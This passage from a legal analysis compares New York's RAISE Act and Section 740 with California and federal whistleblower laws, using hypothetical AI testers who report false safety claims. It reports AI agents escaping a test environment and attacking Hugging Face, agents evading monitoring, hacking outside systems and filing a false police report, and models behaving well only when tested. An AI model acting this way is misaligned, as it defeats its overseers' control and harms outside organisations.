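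New York Attorney General Letitia James tried this against Amazon. Her office began investigating in March 2020 after complaints that the company was taking few precautions against COVID-19 at its New York facilities (NY1, 2021). That month Christian Smalls led a protest at JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island. Amazon fired him, saying he had broken a paid quarantine to attend (Stempel, 2022). His colleague Derrick Palmer received a final written warning for violating social distancing, according to Good Morning America's *New York attorney general sues Amazon over 'flagrant disregard' of COVID-19 safety*.

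In February 2021, Amazon sued New York Attorney General Letitia James, arguing that her office had no authority over workplace responses to COVID-19 or over retaliation against workers who protested them, according to JURIST's *Amazon sues New York AG for regulating its COVID-19 response* (2021). James sued Amazon days later, alleging that it had "repeatedly and persistently" failed to protect workers, as quoted in Fox Business' *NY attorney general sues Amazon over alleged COVID-19 workplace safety failures*.

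James relied on Section 740 and on Labor Law Section 215, which protects complaints about violations of the Labor Law. The complaint alleged that other workers now feared punishment for raising safety concerns. James sought reinstatement and lost pay for Smalls, and liquidated and emotional-distress damages for both men, according to Law360's *NY AG Sues Amazon Over COVID-19 Worker Protections*.

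The trial court refused to dismiss the case in October 2021, but the Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously reversed in *People v Amazon.com* (2022). It held that the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on collective action by workers, preempted both retaliation claims. That law protects "concerted activities" for workers' "mutual aid or protection", and the claims rested partly on protests about working conditions. Only the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that administers the law, could decide the claims.

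The court added that even if federal law only arguably protected the protests, a state lawsuit risked a conflicting result because the NLRB already had a case with essentially the same allegations. It dismissed the separate claim about COVID-19 precautions as moot because New York had withdrawn the guidance that James wanted to enforce.

In the Illinois Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2022), fourteen other states and the District of Columbia supported James's request for permission to appeal. The request does not seem to have changed the result, since *New York Labor & Employment Law*, a later survey by Duby, Redmond and Talerico, presents the First Department's decision as the outcome.

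The court did not rule out Section 740 enforcement by the Attorney General. James could try again on behalf of AI employees if their reports fall outside federal labor law and the company's conduct was repeated or persistent. The RAISE Act's penalties wouldn't cover retaliation by itself, but they could apply if a large developer broke a promise in its frontier AI framework not to retaliate.

### AI staff who complain together

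*People v Amazon.com* is unlikely to block a claim by a tester who complained alone, and only about a false system card, because federal labor law generally protects group action. A joint complaint is riskier. If a company fires five testers who all signed a letter, it could argue that only the NLRB can hear their claims.

The testers' best answer is that they were trying to protect the public, whereas the Amazon workers were trying to protect themselves. The NLRB drew this distinction in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), in which two nurses called a New York State hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The board held that federal labor law did not protect the call because the nurses were concerned about the residents, not their own working conditions. A letter limited to a false biological-weapons result seems similar.

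The answer is weaker if the same letter also asks for shorter hours or an end to threats against staff who speak up. Those are working conditions, and the First Department dismissed even claims that rested only "in part" on protests about them. Testers who want to raise both subjects would be wise to send separate letters, though they may still have trouble if the company fires them for both.

Federal labor law generally excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors. A head of safety who signs the letter could therefore keep a Section 740 claim even if the other signatories lose theirs.

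Signatories whose Section 740 claims fail for this reason could still turn to the NLRB, which can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages. They would normally have only six months to file a charge there, compared with two years to sue under Section 740. Filing early would preserve that option, but the company could then cite the pending charge as a reason to dismiss the state lawsuit. The First Department relied on that reason in Amazon's case. The testers need advice on this choice within weeks of being fired.

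## Why has New York no AI whistleblower clause, and what do California and federal law offer?

New York's legislature put an employee protection clause in the RAISE Act bill in March 2025 and took it out in June, three days before passing the bill. The Assembly sponsor explained the removal by saying that the state's Labor Law already covered most of the same conduct. California kept its clause in SB 53. That clause protects fewer people than Section 740 but makes retaliation easier for them to prove. Federal law protects some reports about false statements to investors and sometimes provides a financial award for them.

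### The clause New York dropped

Section 1422 of the March 2025 bill, as published by the New York State Senate, barred a large developer from retaliating against an employee who gave information to the company or the Attorney General. The employee needed "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm, the forerunner of the term "catastrophic risk", meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, involving either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model that did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

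The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". That would have helped the biologist who thought a multiple-choice virology test was nearly worthless, and the researcher who thought a new model was too dangerous to release. Under Section 740, both have to show a *specific* danger. Section 1422 did not include that word, and its use of "unreasonable" would have let them argue that even a small chance of a pandemic was too great a risk to take for an earlier release. They would still have needed some evidence about the model, because a general fear of AI is not reasonable cause to believe anything about one company's activities.

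The clause also protected people whom Section 740 leaves out or may leave out: corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It bound a large developer's contractors too, and the report only had to concern the developer's activities. The clause would therefore have barred the Brooklyn testing firm from firing its biologist for reporting a danger at the developer, which Section 740 probably allows.

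For ordinary staff, the bill used a definition of "employee" from elsewhere in the Labor Law that refers to a "mechanic, workingman or laborer working for another for hire". A company might have argued that a research scientist is none of these. Section 740 has its own definition, which avoids that argument.

Section 1422 would have been a poor substitute for Section 740 in other ways. It did not protect employees for reporting a violation alone, so it would not have protected an employee who reported a missing summary. To be protected, the tester with the false system card would have had to believe that the company was risking mass casualties, not just that it had published the wrong result.

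The remedies were also weak. An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the employee. The clause did not mention lost pay. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, conceded in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from about a month before the legislative session ended, that $10,000 was "nothing compared to the resources here". He said it was the standard figure in New York and that colleagues might see a higher one as opening a Pandora's box.

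### How the clause disappeared

New York issues a new "print" of a bill each time a sponsor amends it. The first amended print, 6953-A, came out on 3 June 2025. The text published by the New York State Senate kept Section 1422 and strengthened one part, so that developers would have had to tell employees about their rights on hiring as well as post a notice.

The second amended print, 6953-B, followed on 9 June, and both houses passed it on 12 June, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text of that print, no longer contains the employee clause, and its Section 1422, headed "Violations", deals with penalties.

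Bores explained that his office believed the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section, as quoted in MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), a newsletter on state legislation. He did not name Section 740 in that quotation, but he almost certainly meant it, because it is the Labor Law's general whistleblower provision.

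A month earlier, Bores had described the overlap differently. He said on the podcast that New York already protected people who reported illegal behavior, and that his bill was "just adding that bit about catastrophic risk". This understated the existing law, because since 2022 Section 740 has also protected reports of a danger that breaks no law. Dropping the clause therefore removed less than his description implied.

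His June explanation is therefore fair about the conduct an employee can report, except where the danger is serious but not specific. It doesn't cover the other differences. Section 740 gives little or no protection to the testing firm's biologist and the unpaid adviser, and it requires most employees to tell the company before they tell the state.

The sponsors may have had further reasons for removing the employee clause. The 9 June print scaled back the bill more broadly shortly before the vote, also dropping an annual independent audit and narrowing the definition of critical harm. Bores said on the podcast that he had accepted about 90 per cent of the feedback he received from industry, but that doesn't show that any company asked him to remove the whistleblower clause, and neither sponsor appears to have said publicly that one did.

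### A common mistake about the 2026 amendment

The act Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 already had no whistleblower clause. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, identifies the signed bill as S6953B, the print without the clause. Some accounts instead date the removal to March 2026, when Hochul signed the amending bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the original act had a dedicated section on employees and the amended law "removes this section entirely".

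Cooley probably worked from the earlier print. Its account of the original act also includes the annual audit and a $5 million spending threshold for a single model, which both appear in 6953-A but not in the version that passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* has a related error in a footnote, which cites the passed bill as A 6453A. An unnamed reader gave one of the more accurate accounts in a comment on thezvi's *RTFB*, a June 2025 blog post about the bill. The reader regretted the cut and correctly dated it to version B.

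The date of the cut could matter in a lawsuit. Suppose a company fires the researcher who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous. The company could argue that the legislature considered protecting such reports in 2025 and decided against it, so a court should not stretch Section 740 to cover them. The researcher could answer with Bores's explanation that the legislature dropped the clause because it thought existing law was enough. That answer is much more plausible if the sponsors cut the clause in June 2025 than if the governor demanded the cut. It would still carry limited weight, because one sponsor's remark is weak evidence of what the whole legislature intended, and a 2025 bill is weak evidence of what legislators meant by words they wrote in 1984.

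Hochul had a chance to restore the protection. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she was looking to adopt SB 53's model, which includes whistleblower protections. The amending bill copied much of SB 53, in places almost word for word, but left those protections out. There seems to be no public explanation. California put the developers' duties in its Business and Professions Code and the employees' rights in its Labor Code. New York's drafters were rewriting an article of the General Business Law, so they may have drawn only on the provisions in California's business code.

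### SB 53's protection for risk staff

The employee provisions of SB 53, which begin at section 1107 of the California Labor Code, protect a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A tester who runs biological-weapons evaluations in San Francisco almost certainly qualifies. A communications officer who drafts the system card probably doesn't, even if the officer watched an executive insert the false sentence. An engineer who maintains internal software and finds an AI agent altering its logs is a less clear case. Gantt finds the boundary unclear and quotes a critic who notes that the definition excludes contractors, consultants and external auditors.

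A covered employee can report either of two things, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it:

- the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules;
- the developer's activities create a catastrophic risk that puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger".

The second ground is narrower than its counterpart in Section 740, which does not restrict the danger to listed risks. Under SB 53, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Gantt gives the example of models that make users emotionally attached and contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee who reported that would probably not meet California's test, since the harm does not come from a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. Because SB 53 also requires a *specific* danger, it would help a researcher with a general fear of a new model little more than Section 740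 does.

Under SB 53, an employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee doesn't have to tell the company first. In a California statute, "the Attorney General" means California's, so a tester in San Francisco who writes only to New York's Attorney General may fall outside SB 53 as well as Section 740. Sending the same report to California's Attorney General would solve this, because California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk closely resembles New York's.

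SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures. If a company sued the San Francisco tester for breaking a confidentiality agreement, the tester could cite this provision, whereas a tester in Manhattan would have to persuade a judge to apply public policy cases from other fields.

Large frontier developers must run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the report. This quarterly sharing could make it harder for a manager to bury a warning about a failed test, because the board would receive it automatically.

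California's rules on proof also favor the employee. An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If the tester who made a protected report also copied an archive of colleagues' messages, the company would need strong evidence that it would have fired the tester for the copying alone, whereas under New York law the tester might have to prove that the company would not have done so.

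Under SB 53, a court can issue an injunction and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Unlike Section 740, SB 53 has no provision that lets an employer recover fees for a baseless lawsuit. But its employee provisions don't list the damages an employee can recover, so a dismissed tester would be wise to add a claim under California's general whistleblower statute.

### California's general statute

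California Labor Code section 1102.5 applies to employees at any kind of company. It protects a report to a government or law enforcement agency, or to someone at the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. SB 53 is a state statute, so a communications officer who isn't a "covered employee" under SB 53 can still be protected for reporting a false system card. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation.

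The statute doesn't protect a report of danger that involves no violation, so the two California laws together leave a gap that New York doesn't have. Neither covers an engineer in San Francisco who sees a serious danger but no broken law, and whose job has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The same engineer in Manhattan could rely on Section 740's protection for reports of danger.

California law is more generous than New York's in some situations. Section 1102.5 protects employees whose employer *believes* they have made a report or are about to make one. Suppose three testers ran the biological-weapons test, one of them complains anonymously, and the company fires the wrong one. The fired tester has a claim in California. Section 740 forbids retaliation "because such employee" made a report, and the fired tester made none. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee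 because a family member made a report. That would cover many couples who work at the same lab, though perhaps not unmarried ones.

The California Supreme Court has read the statute broadly. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), it held that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the violation. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), it confirmed that employees need only prove that the report was a contributing factor, not that the employer's stated reason was false. The employer then faces the same "clear and convincing" burden as under SB 53.

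Section 1102.5 has an exception that could cause trouble at an AI company: it does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. A tester who reports a failed test without describing how the company built the model should be safe, but one who attaches a description of a training method would depend on the federal trade-secret immunity.

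Gantt notes that a California employee who loses a job for disclosing a serious risk might also sue outside the statutes, for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. California's courts recognised that claim in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* in 1980, three years before New York's highest court refused to do so in *Murphy*. The claim allows damages for emotional distress, which Section 740 doesn't provide.

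### Federal law on statements to investors

No federal statute yet specifically protects reports about AI safety. The most useful existing statutes concern fraud, so an employee has to connect the safety problem to something the company told investors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries. It protects reports of suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, and of suspected violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. The report can go to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. A letter to New York's Attorney General does not qualify, but an earlier email to a supervisor about the same fraud would.

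Sarbanes-Oxley is easier for employees to use than Section 740 in two respects. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The act also invalidates agreements that would force an employee to arbitrate such a claim, whereas a New York tester with an arbitration clause would probably have to arbitrate a Section 740 claim.

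The act might also help the biologist at the testing firm. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Suppose a publicly traded developer tells shareholders that an outside firm has cleared its new model, but the biologist knows that the firm tested an older one. If the biologist reported suspected shareholder fraud and the testing firm retaliated, the biologist could sue the firm under the act, even though Section 740 may not allow a suit. Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Lawson* extends, so the claim would be uncertain.

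An employee must file a complaint with the US Department of Labor within 180 days, and can take the case to a federal court if the department hasn't decided it after another 180 days. The tester fired on 1 April 2027 would have until 28 September 2027 to file, about eighteen months before the Section 740 deadline.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also offers rewards to people who voluntarily give the SEC original information. If the information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects. Employees of private companies are eligible, and whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The RAISE Act offers no reward, and its maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, would not exceed the SEC program's threshold.

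Dodd-Frank also lets an employee sue for retaliation, usually within six years, and recover double back pay. But the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the employee must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation. The tester who emails a supervisor on 1 March and writes to New York's Attorney General on 11 March has no Dodd-Frank claim, even if the fraud is clear. Sending the SEC a copy before the retaliation would change that if the false card deceived investors as well as the public.

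These laws cover only some safety problems, because many breaches of a frontier AI framework would not matter to investors. If the developer used a false safety claim to sell the model to the federal government, the False Claims Act may be a better fit. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 per cent of what the government recovers.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

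Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal bill on AI whistleblowers in May 2025. According to Gantt, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and would not be limited to frontier developers. It covers three kinds of report:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal an AI system;
- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
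- a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety.

The provision on security lapses would clearly protect an employee who reports poorly guarded model weights, a report that New York's data security law does not fit well. The provision on violations would not cover a breach of the RAISE Act, because that is state law. An employee who reports such a breach would have to show a danger instead, and would face the same dispute over the word "specific" as under Section 740. Because *Chambers* is a federal case, it would probably carry more weight under the federal provisions than in a New York court.

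Gantt considers the bill better than SB 53 because it covers more people and subjects, and urges Congress to pass it. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, has also campaigned for a federal law, according to Whistleblower Network News. The reader who commented on thezvi's post thought New York's dropped clause was arguably the better drafted of the two.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to introduce it again.

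### The laws side by side

| Law | Who it protects | Which reports | Outside recipients | Link between report and punishment | Main remedies and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 740 | Employees, former employees and most individual contractors | Violations of any law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Any public body, usually after telling the company | Unsettled, but probably that the company would not have acted without the report | Lost pay, reinstatement or front pay, penalty up to $10,000, punitive damages; two years |
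| SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | SB 53 violations; specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk | California's Attorney General; federal authorities | Contributing factor | Injunction and legal fees; no list of damages |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees generally, including suspected whistleblowers and their relatives | Violations of statutes, rules and regulations | Any government or law enforcement agency | Contributing factor | Lost pay and other damages, penalty up to $10,000, legal fees; generally three years |
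| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of public companies, their subsidiaries and some contractors | Shareholder, mail, wire and bank fraud; violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies; Congress | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages; 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Retaliation "because of" the report | Double back pay, reinstatement, rewards of 10 to 30 per cent; usually six years |
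| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill only) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; security lapses; unaddressed dangers | Federal authorities; Congress | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

Section 740 covers the widest range of subjects of the laws in the table that are now in force. An employee doesn't have to work on risk, and the violation doesn't have to involve AI, fraud or federal law. A salesperson in Manhattan who learns that the company has hidden a failed test can report it, and so can an accountant who finds that the company has falsified its revenue to stay below the RAISE Act's $500 million threshold. Section 740 is also the only one of these laws that protects ordinary staff who report a public danger that involves no violation and has no link to catastrophic risk.

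The employer-notice rule is the clearest disadvantage of New York's law, since none of the other laws requires the employee to go to the company first. If a tester in California and a tester in New York each report the same false card to their state's Attorney General without telling anyone at work, the Californian is protected, but the New Yorker is protected only if one of the five exceptions applies.

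New York also has no equivalent of SB 53's rule against restrictive contracts, and doesn't require AI companies to provide an internal reporting channel. A pending state bill, the Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act, might help a little with contracts. The legislature approved it in June 2026, and it concerns agreements in which workers give up rights or remedies under the Labor Law, which includes Section 740. Kaufman Dolowich's *New York Legislature Approves Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act* (2026), a law firm's note from that month, reported that the governor had not yet signed the bill and that questions about federal preemption remained. A ban on waivers would be most useful against exit agreements that make departing staff release their claims. It would help less against an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which restricts what an employee may disclose without mentioning Section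 740.

### Should New York have a separate clause?

The best argument for a separate clause is that general law is worst at handling reports of dangers no rule covers yet. Legislatures wrote most whistleblower statutes for employees who see a company break a rule, but the most worrying discovery at a frontier developer may be something like a new model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Section 740's danger ground may protect an employee who reports this. Until a court decides what "specific" means for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, though, employees have to decide whether to risk their salary and unvested equity without knowing if the law protects them.

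A separate clause could also protect the staff of outside evaluators when they contradict a developer. The 2025 clause would have done this by binding the developer's contractors.

Internal reporting channels are another reason. A company that must send monthly updates on an anonymous report has an incentive to find out early whether the concern is real. New York instead leaves the employee to find the right supervisor.

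There is also a good case for relying on general law. An employee who uses Section 740 doesn't have to decide whether a problem counts as catastrophic risk, or whether their job involves managing it. A special clause can be too narrow. SB 53 was written for AI whistleblowers, but the communications officer who knows most about a false statement has to rely on a general statute that California already had.

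A special clause can also weaken the general law. If New York protected only risk staff who reported catastrophic risk, a company could argue that the legislature had meant other AI employees to have less protection. The 2025 bill guarded against this by preserving employees' rights under other laws, and any new clause would need to do the same.

Possible federal preemption gives New York another reason to prefer a general whistleblower law. If Congress overrode state laws on AI development, a whistleblower clause inside the RAISE Act could be lost with the rest of the act, while Section 740 would probably remain in force.

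Companies also have a legitimate interest in including the word "specific". Without it, a clause could make it hard to dismiss an employee who objected to every release, whatever the tests showed.

On balance, New York would benefit from adding SB 53's rules on contracts, internal channels and proof to Section 740, where they would help a nurse or a bank trader as much as an AI tester. It would gain little by copying SB 53's definition of a covered employee, which is narrower than New York's. Two of the missing protections belong in an AI law instead. One would give the staff of outside evaluators a right to report the developer. The other would clarify whether an unreasonable risk of catastrophe counts as a danger when the company has broken no rule. The legislature had a draft of both in June 2025. With Section 740's remedies instead of the $10,000 penalty, that draft would have protected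 the biologist in Brooklyn and given the worried researcher a much better claim.

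## Are employee reports likely to start RAISE Act cases?

Employee reports will probably start some RAISE Act cases, but the first cases are more likely to begin with an incident that outsiders noticed or a gap in a published document. Employee reports matter more when a company makes false claims about its tests. If a company presents an earlier model's biological-weapons result as the released model's, for example, hardly anyone outside the company can detect the error, so the Attorney General will probably learn of it only if an employee reports it.

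### What only employees can check

The RAISE Act doesn't require an outside audit. A company writes its own framework, chooses most of its tests and summarises the results for the public. It can redact parts of what it publishes, and outsiders can't read the test log.

A bad test result isn't enough for a case either. When Governor Hochul proposed replacing the original act with SB 53's language, Lapowsky pointed out in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the new text wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. The enacted law doesn't prevent such a release either, unless the company's own framework rules it out. The Attorney General therefore has to show that the company made a false statement, broke a commitment or omitted a required disclosure, and the proof will often be in internal records.

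An outside researcher could run the biological-weapons test on the released model. But public models usually have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, and the company may have run its own test with those safeguards switched off. A different score would therefore be suspicious, but it wouldn't show which version the company had tested.

Employees don't see everything, though. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. If an automated monitor misses an agent's misconduct, employees may not know about it either.

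In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If so, its staff could not have reported the attack while it was going on. But the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. An employee who saw those signs could have reported them.

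### What outsiders have found without inside help

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found what it considers breaches of SB 53 by reading public documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project pointed out that the system cards for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

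OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

An employee could strengthen a complaint like this by saying whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and left them out of the cards, or never assigned them. The cards don't show which happened. Under the RAISE Act, leaving out a completed assessment could make the transparency report incomplete, while skipping a promised assessment would violate the framework.

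The Midas Project's method works best for finding omissions. If OpenAI had published a tier for every risk, an outsider couldn't have told whether tests supported those tiers. Companies can also respond to such complaints by filling in the missing sections. Over time, more of the remaining violations may be ones that only employees can see.

Victims and reporters are good at finding a different kind of problem. In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in California. The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on press reports that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

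Each of those incidents affected an outside organisation that could investigate or complain, whereas a skipped test affects nobody outside the company until something goes wrong. The RAISE Act creates no private right of action, so non-profits couldn't bring a similar case under it, but they could send their evidence to the Attorney General.

### What developers will file with the state

From January, the DFS office will receive developers' incident reports and large developers' summaries of risks from internal use. It must consider passing them to the Attorney General.

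Companies are unlikely to admit to a false statement in these filings, but they may contradict themselves. Suppose a company tells the public that its monitoring reliably catches misbehaving agents, then sends the DFS office a summary describing agents that regularly evaded that monitoring. An official who read both could start an inquiry without a tip. But the office would need enough technical staff to notice the contradiction, and it announced its first full-time employee only in autumn 2026.

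Incident reports will reveal less than the legislature first intended. According to Lapowsky, the original act required a report once a company had "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm, while the governor's proposal required one only after harm had occurred. The enacted text requires a report before anyone is harmed only when a model deceives its developer.

OpenAI might not have had to report even the attack on Hugging Face. There is no public sign that the attack killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so the reporting requirement would have applied only if the agents' behavior met the deception test.

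Employees can also use the DFS office's public reporting mechanism. The New York State Senate's text exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests and doesn't limit the exemption to developers' reports, so an employee's report should be exempt too. Because the office doesn't have to read these reports, an employee who thinks an incident also involved a false statement or a broken commitment has reason to send the evidence to the Attorney General as well.

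### California's first year under SB 53

California's SB 53 has imposed similar duties since January 2026 and includes a whistleblower clause, so the state's experience is an early indication of where cases may come from. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He announced a lawsuit on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

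The caption of that lawsuit cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law to sue over violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still matter. There appears to be no public case yet that seeks SB 53's own penalties, including any over the Midas Project's allegations.

Nothing public suggests that an employee started the California case. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but the warning is general and doesn't identify a broken rule. Employees may still have reported problems, since officials normally keep tips confidential and the law is less than a year old.

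The case also suggests that employees could be more useful after an investigation begins. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An employee who knew where the company recorded incidents, or who had attended a meeting about one, could tell investigators what to demand. In New York, that employee wouldn't have to notify the company first.

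However, investigators can learn a lot without insiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### How the Attorney General's office receives a tip

The New York Attorney General's office has run a whistleblower portal since October 2019. People can use it to send documents and exchange messages electronically "without their identity being traceable", according to the office's press release (quoted in Orrick, 2019). In 2019, users had to download Tor, software that hides where internet traffic comes from, and received a code for later messages about their complaint (Maimin and McGee, 2019, *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*). These details may have changed since then.

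Two-way messages matter in a technical case. If the tester writes only that "the biology result is from the wrong model", an investigator will need to ask how the company labels its versions and who keeps the log. The tester can answer without giving their name, as long as they keep the code.

But the portal can't hide what the tester does elsewhere. A company that monitors its laptops may notice someone installing Tor or opening the test log at midnight, so the tester should use a personal device and avoid searching for files they don't need for work. A copied document can also identify its source if only three people had access to it. Investigators can reduce that risk by demanding that document and others from the company, then using the company's copy in court.

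The tester may not stay anonymous through a lawsuit, because they may be the best witness if the state needs someone to explain the log to a jury. Before sending anything, the tester could have a lawyer ask the office how it would protect the tester's identity and when it might have to reveal it.

The office said in 2019 that it particularly wanted complaints about industries with "opaque" operations, according to Maimin and McGee. Whistleblower Network News' *New York Attorney General Calls for Crypto Whistleblowers to Come Forward* describes Attorney General James's later appeal to people working in cryptocurrency. The September 2026 alert to AI workers therefore follows an established practice, but it's hard to judge how well these appeals work without knowing how many useful tips they produced.

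### From a tip to a subpoena

The RAISE Act's penalty section lets the Attorney General sue but doesn't mention subpoenas. For those, the office can rely on Executive Law Section 63(12), the statute it used against Amazon, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The office can "take proof" and issue subpoenas when it is considering such a case, according to the text quoted in Cetient's *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens, Inc. v. Lefkowitz*.

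A complaint can be enough to start this process. In a case excerpted by Leagle, consumers and publishers had complained about misleading renewal notices for magazine subscriptions, and the court held that the Attorney General's subpoenas were within his "broad authority". A company can ask a judge to cancel a subpoena. New York courts expect the office to have some factual basis for its inquiry, but it doesn't have to prove a violation first. A tip that names the model, the test and the date would give the office a much better basis than a general warning that the company is careless.

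A single false system card that stays online for thousands of readers could count as both repeated and persistent misconduct. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, and Trellis' *1975 Amendment to 63(12)* shows that "persistent" includes continuing a fraudulent or illegal act. The company might argue that one card meets neither definition, but that argument looks weak.

New York may already have some experience investigating AI companies. In June 2026 several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about the safety of its users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reported that New York served the subpoena, which sought records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. A RAISE Act investigation would need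 different expertise, such as the ability to judge whether a biological-weapons test was valid.

From January, investigators will at least know whom to contact, because each large developer's disclosure statement must name three people, the first of whom is responsible for receiving inquiries from government bodies.

### What would prove that a statement was false

Suppose the tester's report about the card released on 11 March 2027 leads to a subpoena. The state would need evidence on four points.

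| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the company state? | The published card, with a record of when it was online |
| Was the statement false? | The test log and training records, which show the version tested and what changed afterward |
| Was the error material? | Results from a repeat test, and the framework's threshold for adding safeguards |
| Did the company make the statement in good faith and reasonably? | Drafts of the card, comments on them, and messages between the writers and the testers |

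The company may have redacted relevant details from the card, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators could demand it. That duty covers only what the company redacted from its publications, not every test log, which is one reason for the state to act quickly on a tip.

Materiality may be the hardest point to prove. If a repeat test gives nearly the same score, the company can argue that the mistake changed nothing. The state could answer that readers relied on the claim that someone had tested the released model, whatever the score. In 2019 the New York attorney general lost a case accusing Exxon Mobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, because the judge found that the state hadn't proved any material misstatement. That case arose under other laws, but it shows that a long investigation can fail on materiality.

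The employer-notice rule could help the state show that the company did not act in good faith. The tester emailed two supervisors about the error on 1 March, ten days before the company published the card. That email makes it difficult for the company to claim an honest mistake. If an employee sent an anonymous tip without first warning anyone at the company, the state might learn of the same false result but have much less evidence of what managers knew.

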